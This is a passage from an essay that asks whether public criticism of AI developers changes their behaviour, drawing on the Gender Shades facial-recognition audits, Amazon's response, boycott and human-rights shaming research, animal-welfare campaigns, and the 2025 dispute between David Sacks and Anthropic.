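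Almost none of the arguments for speaking out require judging anyone's character. Miller's is the exception, because it relies on ostracism, which targets people rather than policies. A recruit can turn down a job because the work is dangerous, and an investor can sell shares for the same reason. Laws regulate what companies do. A competitor can avoid repeating an act that got another company into trouble, but it learns little from hearing that the other company's founder is a bad man. Soares asks people to name the danger, and when he moderated the comments on his post, he treated the question of whether AI companies' employees are evil as a distraction. Yudkowsky could have warned people away from OpenAI in his 2021 tweet without judging its founders' lives. Candour is a reason to condemn someone's character only if the critic believes the charge and the audience needs to know it.

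Character does matter when the public has to rely on a leader's word. If a developer offers voluntary promises in place of a law, legislators need to know whether its chief executive keeps promises. But a critic can inform them by listing the promises the executive has broken, which legislators can check for themselves.

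## What happened when an audit named companies

The audit of facial-recognition companies is a rare case in which critics named their targets and criticised something measurable, which researchers later measured again. The original critics were Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research. They published in 2018 and studied bias, not catastrophic risk, so the case can't show how a developer would react today to a warning that its models may kill everyone. But it includes evidence of how the companies acted, while the stories about Musk and LeCun rely heavily on the two men's statements.

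### A test with faces from six parliaments

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that labels a photographed face as male or female. The two existing test sets they examined consisted mostly of light-skinned people, so a product could score well on them while failing on darker-skinned people. They instead collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries that elect many women and differ widely in skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six standard skin types, and the researchers classed the three lightest types as lighter and the three darkest as darker.

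In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The products labelled 88% to 94% of the faces correctly, but they mislabelled between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. To check whether poor photographs from some African parliaments explained this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of consistent quality and showed both light-skinned and dark-skinned members. The products still did worst on darker-skinned women.

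The researchers then used coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security in which researchers tell a company privately about a fault and set a deadline before publishing it under the company's name. This gives the company time to repair the flaw before criminals learn of it, and the deadline stops the company from delaying indefinitely. On 19 December 2017 the three companies received the paper with their names left out. The *New York Times* reported the results with the names on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on 24 February. She also presented IBM's results for an updated version of its product, so IBM got some credit for responding.

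Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto later joined Buolamwini to find out what the companies had done. Their paper, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), also explains why an audit should name several competitors. If an audit names no companies, the public doesn't know whom to press, and if it names only one, the others have less reason to react. When an audit compares several, each has to worry that another will fix the problem first. Safety ratings of AI developers are based partly on the same reasoning.

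This procedure avoids the problem Andrew Critch raised about OpenAI, that critics punish the companies that disclose most. The auditors used each product as an ordinary paying developer would, so a company couldn't escape the test by publishing less about itself. They also criticised error rates, not anyone's character, and it was obvious what the companies could do about the errors.

The researchers presented the audit as independent of the companies, although Gebru worked for Microsoft, which had the lowest error rate of the three. IBM updated its product even though it could have dismissed the audit as a competitor's attack.

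### The repeat audit

On 21 August 2018 Buolamwini and Raji ran the portraits through the three products again. They also tested products from two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon and a small firm, Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Days until new version | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
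|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 190 | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | – | not measured | 22.5% | not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | – | not measured | 31.4% | not measured | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points on darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.66% and Kairos's was 6.60%, both higher than those of the three named companies, though neither company's system made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

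The delays only make sense if counted from the private notice in December. Microsoft's 189 days then end in late June 2018, and VentureBeat also places its update in June. IBM's 66 days end on 23 February, two weeks after its name appeared in the *New York Times*. That is little time to collect data, retrain a product and release it, so IBM had probably begun while the criticism was still private. But it knew that publication was coming, and nobody can say whether it would have moved as fast otherwise.

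### How much of the improvement came from being named

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we don't know whether they improved over the same period as the named companies. If they had not, that would be good evidence that naming had an effect. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women could have been about 62% that year, in which case it improved as much as Face++ without being named, or 31%, in which case it did not improve at all. Buolamwini and Raji acknowledged that they could not tell how fast the two unnamed companies had changed.

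The researchers did not choose the two companies at random either. They picked Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, and Amazon because it had emerged that police were using its software and that Amazon was promoting it to them. Criticism had therefore already affected both companies. Kairos's founder had written about the findings in the press, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had published a hostile test of Amazon's product less than a month before the repeat audit. This makes the comparison too weak to show what the companies named in *Gender Shades* would have done had they not been named.

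The products improved most on darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, and hardly at all on lighter-skinned men. This pattern is less informative than it looks, because error rates for lighter-skinned men were already below 1% and almost any general improvement would have produced it.

IBM's and Microsoft's announcements are better evidence. When they released their new versions, both companies referred to *Gender Shades* and said that they had improved on the groups it compared. IBM had no obvious reason to mention the audit unless it had played some part in the improvements. Microsoft's acknowledgement is weaker evidence, because the company may have wanted to credit Gebru, its own researcher. Megvii's reaction is harder to judge, because Buolamwini and Raji looked only at English-language statements. The audit very probably sped up the changes at IBM and Microsoft, though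 the figures can't show by how much.

The companies may also have merely learned to pass this test. Buolamwini and Raji had not shared their portraits with any company, but the 2018 paper contained enough detail for a company to assemble a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the auditors' 17.0%. The rates differed because IBM counted only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer.

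In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) partly checked these results on different faces. In October 2019 they tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. No earlier audit had named Clarifai. The gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups when labelling faces as male or female was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai. Microsoft's improvement was evidently not confined to photographs of parliamentarians. Clarifai, like Kairos, had no earlier measurement, so it is an equally imperfect comparison.

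The same researchers found that Microsoft and Amazon still had gaps of about 29 points when estimating people's ages, a task for which nobody had publicly shamed them. The researchers suggested that companies might fix only what an audit tests. The audited errors did fall, so the response was more than cosmetic, but this pattern would worry a critic who wanted companies to look for such failures themselves. Estimating age is also harder, and all three products did it badly, so the comparison doesn't prove that the companies ignored everything outside the audit.

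Some of the companies' efforts to improve caused new harm. IBM assembled a large set of varied faces from Flickr photographs that the copyright owners had allowed others to reuse, but the people pictured had never agreed to the use of their images in facial-recognition research. Raji and colleagues also worried that audits could make harmful uses look respectable. Software that labels people as male or female excludes some people even when it works as intended, and a more accurate surveillance tool may be worse for those under surveillance. A critic who opposes the whole technology could therefore think a successful audit had partly backfired, even though no company hardened.

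The auditors also asked for an improvement the companies already wanted, because software that makes fewer mistakes is a better product. Many AI-risk researchers want developers to stop training more powerful models, which would mean giving up their main business. The auditors could also measure mistakes by running the same photographs through a product twice, but no one can measure the chance of a catastrophe that way. The audit is therefore a better precedent for demands such as fixing a safeguard that testers can repeatedly break than for demands to stop training.

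### Amazon calls the research misleading

The repeat audit, published in January 2019, named Amazon, as the first had named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii a year before. Amazon reacted very differently from those companies. Within days, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), responded in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He called the research "misleading" and said that it drew false conclusions.

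Wood objected that the researchers had used facial analysis, which guesses whether a face is male or smiling, to judge facial recognition, a separate feature that matches a face to a particular person. He also said that they had not reported a confidence threshold, although Amazon told police to disregard matches below 99%, and that they had tested a version Amazon later replaced, in November 2018. He said Amazon's own test of the new version, on more than 12,000 images of people from six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in accuracy. Wood added that the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to work with them. Buolamwini said she had not expected a "hostile" reaction.

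Amazon had some outside support. ITIF, a think tank whose president had called fear of advanced AI Luddite paranoia, published *Note to Press* (2019), which accused nearly all the press coverage of confusing analysis with recognition. But 26 researchers signed an open letter calling on Amazon to stop selling its Rekognition software to police. They included Yoshua Bengio and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* later put the number of signatories at about 45.

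According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, the signatories argued that bias in one kind of face software is a reason to worry about the other, whatever the technical relationship between them. They pointed out that a sheriff's office using Rekognition had admitted ignoring Amazon's recommended threshold, so tests at that threshold did not reflect how police used the software. They also objected to Amazon sorting its test images by ethnicity, because people of the same ethnicity can have very different skin tones.

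Neither side was wholly right. Amazon was correct that the version tested in August was out of date by January, and IBM's figures show how much a threshold can matter. The 0.50-point gap in October 2019 suggests that Amazon's newer software was much better at this task. But that does not discredit the 31.4% error rate that the auditors measured on the old version, which Amazon had been selling. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching algorithms in 2019 and found that many wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The problem was therefore not confined to facial analysis, though the tests did not establish how Rekognition would have done.

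### Did Amazon harden?

Amazon's stated position hardly moved in either direction, although Wood's reply sounds like a company hardening its stance. Wood (2018) had already taken the same line in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, which disputed how the ACLU did its test. Amazon also told the ACLU that life would be much worse if society outlawed new technology because some people might abuse it. It was defending police use in July 2018, six months before the repeat audit appeared, and CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* notes that the head of AWS, Andy Jassy, was still defending it in February 2020.

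Amazon's conduct, as far as outsiders could see, moved towards the critics. It improved the product, but dated the main improvement to November 2018. The audit's publicity the following January can't have caused that update, though private notice or earlier criticism might have. Amazon also said, in its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders, that in early 2020 it had changed its legal terms to require police forces using Rekognition in criminal investigations to publicly disclose their use of facial recognition. This is Amazon's own account, but it describes a concession made before the protests of summer 2020.

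It would be evidence of hardening if Amazon had courted police customers more eagerly after January 2019 than it otherwise would have. Sales records might show whether it did. Congressman Jimmy Gomez asked for a list of Amazon's law-enforcement customers in February 2019, but in a letter to Jeff Bezos the following year he complained that he still had no adequate answer (Gomez, 2020). He was also still waiting for answers to questions from 2018, so Amazon's reticence began before January 2019. The available evidence suggests that Amazon disputed the findings but did not become more committed to selling to police.

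The public denial may at least have made it harder for Amazon to back down later. If so, the delay was small. Microsoft and IBM had accepted the original audit's findings, but they didn't announce limits on police use until June 2020, the same week as Amazon.

### Why Amazon stopped selling to police

On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police brutality spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software. Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until Congress passed a law governing the technology.

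The timing suggests that the protests and IBM's withdrawal were the immediate causes. The repeat audit had been public for 17 months, and three companies with different histories acted within four days. Amazon did not mention the research. It said that Congress seemed ready to regulate the technology and that a year might give legislators enough time. Its shareholders had rejected proposals about Rekognition on 27 May, so Amazon was not carrying out a shareholder vote, though it may have noticed how many shareholders were unhappy.

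The audits probably had their effect through third parties. Buolamwini (2019) cited both in testimony to Congress that May. Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* in a letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to police, and several civil-rights groups cited it in an appeal to Axon, a supplier of police equipment. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to three federal agencies. When the protests came, critics already had figures linking facial recognition to race. In *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, the digital-rights group Access Now called Buolamwini and Raji's research instrumental in exposing the bias, and credited Amazon's decision to years of pressure from campaigners and investors. But Access Now was one of those campaigners, and even without the repeat audit, the ACLU's test would have given protesters a similar charge against Amazon. The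 audits may have helped make police use of facial recognition an issue that summer, but they had not been enough on their own to stop it.

The companies also gave up little. TRT World's *Microsoft joins Amazon, IBM in banning face-recognition sales to police* points out that none of the three was a major supplier to police, and that Microsoft had no American police departments as customers at the time. Less famous companies, such as NEC and Idemia, dominated the business. A developer asked to stop building its most valuable product would have much more to lose.

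### What Amazon allows now

Gomez counted only 102 words in the announcement and asked whether it covered federal agencies or existing contracts. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice", according to Inquirer's *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Its scope was narrow. When the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that the moratorium applied to police departments' use of the face-comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon broke its promise by selling to police in Britain. Amazon denies this.

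The restriction was still in force in August 2026, when AWS restated it for Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*. Police may use Rekognition for other purposes, and may compare faces to find missing people. Amazon's moratorium also does not expressly cover armies, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance*, which discusses a *Guardian* report that the Israeli military had uploaded about 3.5 million photographs for use with the service.

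The lawsuit concerns Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail after police in St. Louis ran a blurry picture of a masked attacker through facial-recognition software. They arrested him in August 2021, more than a year into the moratorium. He alleges that the software was Rekognition, but no court has decided whether it was or whether it failed. AWS said it doesn't look at customers' content without their agreement, and so did not know exactly how the St. Louis police had used its service.

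## What studies of shaming outside AI have found

The facial-recognition audits covered only a handful of companies. Sociologists and political scientists have studied public shaming on a much larger scale, using records of hundreds of boycotted companies and well over a hundred governments. They usually ask whether the target gave way or behaved better afterwards. They seldom ask whether a target that refused became more committed to what it was doing, so most of this research offers only indirect evidence about hardening.

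### Which boycotts win concessions

Brayden King of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management collected boycotts that major American newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, used them to work out which companies concede. Companies gave in more often when the boycott received a lot of media attention, and attention had more effect on those whose reputations had recently declined. About a quarter of boycotts that reach the national press win a concession, according to King (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*

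Toyota was one of the companies that conceded. In May 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced it would increase its spending with minority businesses by 35%.

King (2011) doubted that boycotts work mainly by reducing sales, since consumers seldom change their habits, so in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* he looked at share prices and press coverage. He studied 133 boycotts of 177 companies, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Share prices fell by an average of half a percent after the announcement and, if the boycott continued, by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Boycotts of the most admired companies received 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies too obscure for *Fortune*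 magazine's reputation ranking. King advised admired companies to concede early.

On this evidence, a company may concede because it fears for its reputation, even if its chief executive resents the critics. Shareholders can't punish a privately owned developer by selling its shares on the stock market, but bad press could still deter private investors and recruits.

In the other three-quarters of boycotts, the companies refused. Some may have hardened, while others may have ignored the boycott or decided years earlier never to change, and a record of concessions can't distinguish these cases. Refusing may also have become easier, because companies now face so many boycotts that the public quickly moves on to the next one. King later told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that companies might do better to "wait it out".

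### Answering a boycott with good deeds

Companies can also respond by changing the subject. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted press releases in which companies publicised their charity, environmental work or other good deeds. They compared the six months before a boycott with the six months after it for 221 companies, and matched each with a company that had not been boycotted but was similar in size and reputation and had issued about as many such press releases.

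The boycotted companies' average rose from 2.42 press releases to 3.37, while the matched companies' average fell from 2.61 to about 2.4, so each boycott seems to have produced roughly one extra press release. None of the press releases issued after a boycott mentioned it. The companies did not announce larger donations than before, and their output of other press releases barely changed.

Companies publicised their good deeds more when a boycott was more threatening. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of press releases about good deeds. Companies that had often publicised their good deeds before tended to do so again, although the most admired of them reacted less. McDonnell and King suggest that these admired companies thought their earlier publicity already protected them.

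A press release about good deeds lets a company defend its image without admitting that its critics have a point. A developer criticised for releasing a model too early could announce a grant for safety research without changing its release schedule. This resembles cosmetic compliance, except that the company doesn't even appear to do what its critics asked. But it isn't evidence of hardening, since a company might publicise its charity while quietly giving in.

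Steps a company takes to defend itself against criticism can also make it easier to influence later. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Sarah Soule followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. They argue that companies facing repeated boycotts protect themselves by setting up board committees on social responsibility and publishing reports on their conduct. They also argue that these measures then make the companies more receptive to activists, because outsiders can check the published information and someone inside the company has the job of listening. If AI developers follow the same pattern, a safety report published only to quiet critics could still help those critics a few years later.

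### Shaming governments over human rights

Research on governments offers more direct evidence that targets sometimes behave worse after criticism. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She recorded whether each government had been condemned by Amnesty International, by *Newsweek* or *The Economist*, and by the United Nations Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at political terror (such as murder, torture and forced disappearance) and violations of political rights (such as rigged elections) in the following year. She controlled for each country's earlier record, wealth, population, wars and form of government.

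Terror did not generally fall after shaming, and some forms rose. Each additional source of condemnation was associated with increases of 0.047 points in torture and 0.029 points in disappearances, both on a scale from 0 to 2. These changes are small. When Hafner-Burton combined all forms of terror, the increase was statistically detectable for Amnesty's publicity but not for her combined measure of all three sources. Political rights tended to improve slightly, though the improvement was clearer after three years than after one.

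Hafner-Burton offers several explanations. Some leaders can change an electoral law but can't control every police officer or prison guard. Others make a visible reform and then use violence to cancel its effects, for example by holding the election that foreigners demanded but having the opposition beaten up. Publicity can encourage a government's domestic opponents, which gives a frightened leader a reason to crush them before they organise. Armed groups may also commit atrocities to attract international attention, and the government may respond with more repression.

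Two of these explanations could apply to a developer. A chief executive can publish a safety policy in a week, but changing how hundreds of engineers work under deadlines takes much longer. A developer could also offset a concession elsewhere, for example by promising more safety tests while lobbying against a law that would require them. A critic who looked only at the promise would count the criticism as a success. The explanation about armed groups has no obvious equivalent in a company.

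It is still uncertain whether shaming caused any of the extra violence. A government preparing a crackdown will attract condemnation and then carry out the crackdown. In yearly data, this looks the same as a government becoming more violent because it was criticised. Hafner-Burton warns that terror often follows shaming but is not necessarily caused by it. She tried to correct for how organisations choose their targets, but her corrected estimate for terror was too imprecise to settle the question.

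Shaming may work better when critics have local allies. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes a study by Amanda Murdie and David Davis of about 130 states between 1992 and 2004, which used news reports to track what human-rights organisations did. Murdie and Davis concluded that shaming was followed by improvement when the organisations also had a strong presence inside the country, or when other governments and international bodies also applied pressure. For a company, the counterparts would be employees who share the critics' concern and customers or legislators who act on it.

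### Criticism from rivals and allies

UChicago News reports that Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, found that shaming was often counterproductive while she was working for a human-rights organisation. She has since argued that its effect depends on the relationship between the critic and the target. Her book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Princeton University Press, 2023) draws on survey experiments, case studies and data from many countries.

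When a rival government condemns abuses, the accused leader can tell citizens that the accusation is another hostile act. Giving in would look like submission, and defiance can win approval at home. Criticism from an ally is more believable, because an ally has less reason to invent a complaint and risks damaging a useful friendship by making one. The target also has more to lose by ignoring an ally. But allies are reluctant to criticise each other because they want to protect the friendship. Terman explains in an essay for Public Seminar that shaming is therefore most common between rivals, where it often provokes defiance.

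Terman and Erik Voeten found this pattern in the Universal Periodic Review, a United Nations process in which governments comment on each other's human-rights records. Governments were more lenient towards their strategic partners, but they were also more likely to accept recommendations that came from partners. Accepting a recommendation is easy, however, and a government can do so without acting on it.

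Terman's theory applies fairly well to companies. A developer can't easily dismiss a complaint from a major investor or a partner that supplies its computers as the work of an enemy. An AI-risk researcher who has condemned the developer for years loses nothing by doing so again, so the developer may learn little from it. The intergroup sensitivity effect leads to a similar prediction, but the explanations differ. Terman's relies on what each side has at stake in the relationship, while the psychologists' relies on whether the critic seems entitled to speak.

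Unlike a government, a chief executive doesn't need to win over a nation. Defiance helps chief executives only if the people they depend on reward it. Employees and investors who already see AI-risk researchers as opponents might, but a bank with contracts to protect would probably prefer the dispute to end.

### Shaming that unites a group

Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, explains in a 2020 article how shaming can strengthen the people it is aimed at. When outsiders condemn a practice that members of a group associate with their identity, the members feel publicly humiliated and become angry. Leaders who benefit from the practice then present the criticism as an attack on the whole group and themselves as its defenders. Local reformers lose influence because they seem to be siding with the people who insulted the group.

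In 1929, Protestant missionaries in colonial Kenya demanded that Kikuyu members of their churches renounce female circumcision. Many Kikuyu left and founded their own churches and schools, and Kikuyu nationalists defended the practice. It became a symbol of resistance to colonial rule, which gave people another reason to continue it.

Snyder's argument is based on psychology and historical cases, so it doesn't give a success rate to compare with King's. It addresses hardening more directly than the boycott research does. But historians who look for backlash can always find examples, and they have less reason to write about campaigns that ended quietly.

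A developer's staff could also rally behind their leader, especially if critics call everyone who works there evil. Employees often share a sense of mission and may own part of the company. A colleague who repeats the critics' doubts could then seem disloyal. But employees usually choose their employer, and they can leave for a competitor far more easily than most people can leave their nation. Snyder's mechanism therefore seems more likely in a close-knit company that recruits people who believe in its mission than in a large corporation where AI is one product among many.

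### Animal-welfare campaigns

Animal-welfare groups have developed a campaign method that gives companies a way to end the criticism. The American campaigner Henry Spira used an early version against the cosmetics company Revlon, which tested products in rabbits' eyes. He first approached Revlon privately and asked it to spend 0.01% of its revenue on finding an alternative. After more than a year without success, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in April 1980, asking how many rabbits Revlon blinded "for beauty's sake". By the end of the year Revlon had agreed to give $750,000 to Rockefeller University for research. Spira then praised the company publicly and turned to its competitors, some of which soon paid for similar research.

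Spira's demand was small and specific, and Revlon knew that the attacks would stop if it agreed. The deal paid for scientific work that Revlon had shown no sign of funding before. It did not require Revlon to stop testing on animals straight away, so a campaigner who wanted an immediate ban could have called it superficial.

Groups such as The Humane League and Mercy for Animals now campaign in a similar way. They write to a company and ask it to pledge a change by a deadline, such as using only cage-free eggs by 2025. If it refuses, they organise protests, social media campaigns and complaints to its executives. If it signs, they stop and often thank it publicly.

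By 2024 the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal-welfare groups, had counted more than 2,000 corporate pledges on caged eggs. It reported that companies had fulfilled 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2023. The campaigners compiled these figures, partly from what companies told them. The fulfilment rate gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a supermarket. It also leaves out pledges with later deadlines, and several large American grocers had fallen far behind on theirs for 2025.

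The share of laying hens kept outside cages is a better measure of what changed. In the United States it rose from less than a tenth in 2014 to about 40% in 2024. Some of this increase came from laws in California and Massachusetts that banned the sale of most eggs from caged hens. Nobody can say exactly how much of it the corporate campaigns caused, but the campaigns and the laws probably reinforced each other by giving farmers two reasons to invest in new barns.

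The farming industry did fight back in other ways. After activists secretly filmed conditions on farms, several states, including Iowa in 2012, passed industry-backed laws restricting such filming. Courts later struck down some of these laws. The laws were a form of retaliation and concealment, and they came from the producers whose business the films attacked. Changing can be harder for a farmer, who may have to rebuild the barn, than for a restaurant, which can buy different eggs. A developer asked to stop training powerful models is more like the farmer in this respect.

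### The radical flank effect

Tyler Johnston discussed the radical flank effect in connection with cage-free eggs. The effect is positive when extreme activists make the moderates in their movement seem reasonable, and negative when they discredit the whole cause.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. They kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied the other group's tactics or aims. When the other group used radical tactics, such as damaging property, participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect.

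In six earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less after reading that it had blocked roads or vandalised buildings than after reading about milder protests. In five of the six, they were also less supportive of the cause. So a radical protest might help a moderate organisation while making the public less sympathetic to what both groups want.

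Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that moderates can benefit. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate American civil-rights organisations grew during the 1960s as more militant groups became prominent. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the protest group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The researchers had no unexposed comparison group, because anyone in Britain could have heard about the protests, but people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

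These studies measure the reactions of third parties, and a developer might respond differently from the public. It might negotiate with a polite researcher because it fears protests outside its office if it refuses. It might also treat all AI-risk researchers as one hostile group and stop talking to them. The experiments also compare tactics, so they don't test Johnston's worry about activists who attack the reform that moderates are trying to win.

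Harsh words, such as calling a chief executive reckless on Twitter, are also milder than the tactics in these experiments, like blocking roads. The experiments give no reason to think that radical opinions alone would make other critics look moderate.

### When targets give way

In several of these studies, the target's response depended on who was criticising it. Governments listened more to allies, and human-rights organisations did better with support inside the country. Outsiders and opponents could also succeed. Spira was an outsider with very little money, and King's boycotters were often hostile to their targets, but they had other advantages, such as press coverage or a demand that the company could afford to meet.

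When a demand is specific, the company can tell when it has done enough and the critic can check. Toyota could withdraw one advertisement, and the companies in the *Gender Shades* audit could reduce a measured error rate. Asking an AI developer to "publish the results of these tests before releasing the model" is similarly specific, unlike asking it to "take extinction seriously", although the developer could still run weak tests.

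How much a target must give up to comply probably explains much of why some campaigns succeed and others fail. Revlon could pay $750,000 without changing its business, whereas a dictator who gives up torture and rigged elections may lose power. As with the facial-recognition audits, success with an easy demand, such as publishing an overdue safety report, is poor evidence that shaming would get a developer to stop training stronger models. A developer's refusal of a harder demand is equally poor evidence that criticism hardened it, because it might have refused a polite private request too.

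Finally, a target has more reason to respond if it depends on people who listen to the critic. The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, attacked Heinz because tuna boats supplying its StarKist brand were killing dolphins. The institute's director thought a reputation for slaughtering dolphins would clash with the caring, healthy image Heinz wanted, though he did not claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce Heinz's revenue. In 1990 Heinz agreed to stop buying tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins. King said in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* that a business like the exercise company SoulCycle, which needs customers to turn up in person, is especially vulnerable to a boycott because going to a class is a social activity.

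Most of a developer's customers have never heard of LessWrong, and a company that has built its work around one developer's models may find it inconvenient to switch. Critics are more likely to sway a developer's recruits, some of whom know them or have read their work. A critic whom engineers respect could therefore influence a developer more than a critic with a much larger audience that will never use its products or work there.

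All of this evidence comes from campaigns that attracted attention. McDonnell and King included only boycotts reported in national newspapers, and suspected that the targets of unreported boycotts did not respond at all. The organisations in Hafner-Burton's study also chose their targets selectively. In 2000, only three of the eleven countries with the worst possible score for political terror were among the ten that Amnesty criticised most. Those ten also included the United States and the United Kingdom.

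Private settlements are also missing from studies of public campaigns. In a hypothetical case, campaigners approach 100 companies and 60 agree at once. The campaigners shame the other 40 and win concessions from ten. Anyone who studied only the public campaigns would find a success rate of 25%, although 70 of the 100 companies had agreed. Publicity might seem to have made the remaining 30 stubborn, when the campaigners had gone public because these companies were already stubborn.

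## Criticism from competing developers

Engineers at one AI company are often well qualified to criticise another. They have tested powerful models themselves, so they know how long testing takes and can tell a serious safety report from a thin one. But their employer gains if a competitor looks reckless, so the competitor can dismiss their complaints as marketing. Rochelle Terman describes governments dismissing accusations from rival states in much the same way.

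An audience that knows about this conflict of interest should also learn less from the criticism. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 50% chance that a company skipped its safety tests. An independent expert would complain 80% of the time if it had, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. A complaint from this expert raises the journalist's estimate to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. A competitor's employee would also complain 80% of the time if the company had skipped the tests, but 40% of the time if it hadn't. The employee's complaint raises the estimate to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any critic who benefits from complaining.

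People discount a competitor's criticism only when they have to take its claims on trust. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety report, so it doesn't matter who points out that one is missing.

A self-interested critic can still be right. A developer that spends weeks testing a model loses time to a competitor that doesn't, so it has a commercial reason to want everyone held to the same standard, and the public may want that too. Criticising a competitor is also risky, because outsiders can quote the criticism if the critic's own employer later does the same thing.

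### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of stirring up fear for its own benefit. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, as Lee reported in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025).

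Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. He also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Anthropic had been the only major developer to endorse SB 53, a California law signed the month before. The law requires large AI companies to report on safety, so Anthropic's support for it is weak evidence of a plan to burden startups with paperwork. The law may still have suited Anthropic, which already published safety reports and had less to change than some competitors. Zeff noted that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't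 involve making an enemy of the federal government. Sacks, as a venture capitalist, also had interests at stake.

Anthropic's motives also have no bearing on whether its warnings are true. A company that talks about a danger a lot may be exaggerating it to get a law it wants, or may want the law because the danger is real. Outsiders' tests of the models are better evidence than guesses about what the company's founders feel.

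Anthropic replied politely. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week after Sacks's post, Amodei wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that he strongly agreed with Vice President J. D. Vance's recent comments on AI. He also argued that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics" (quoted in Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). In December he met administration officials and senators from both parties to repair the relationship, according to Jones's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (2025).

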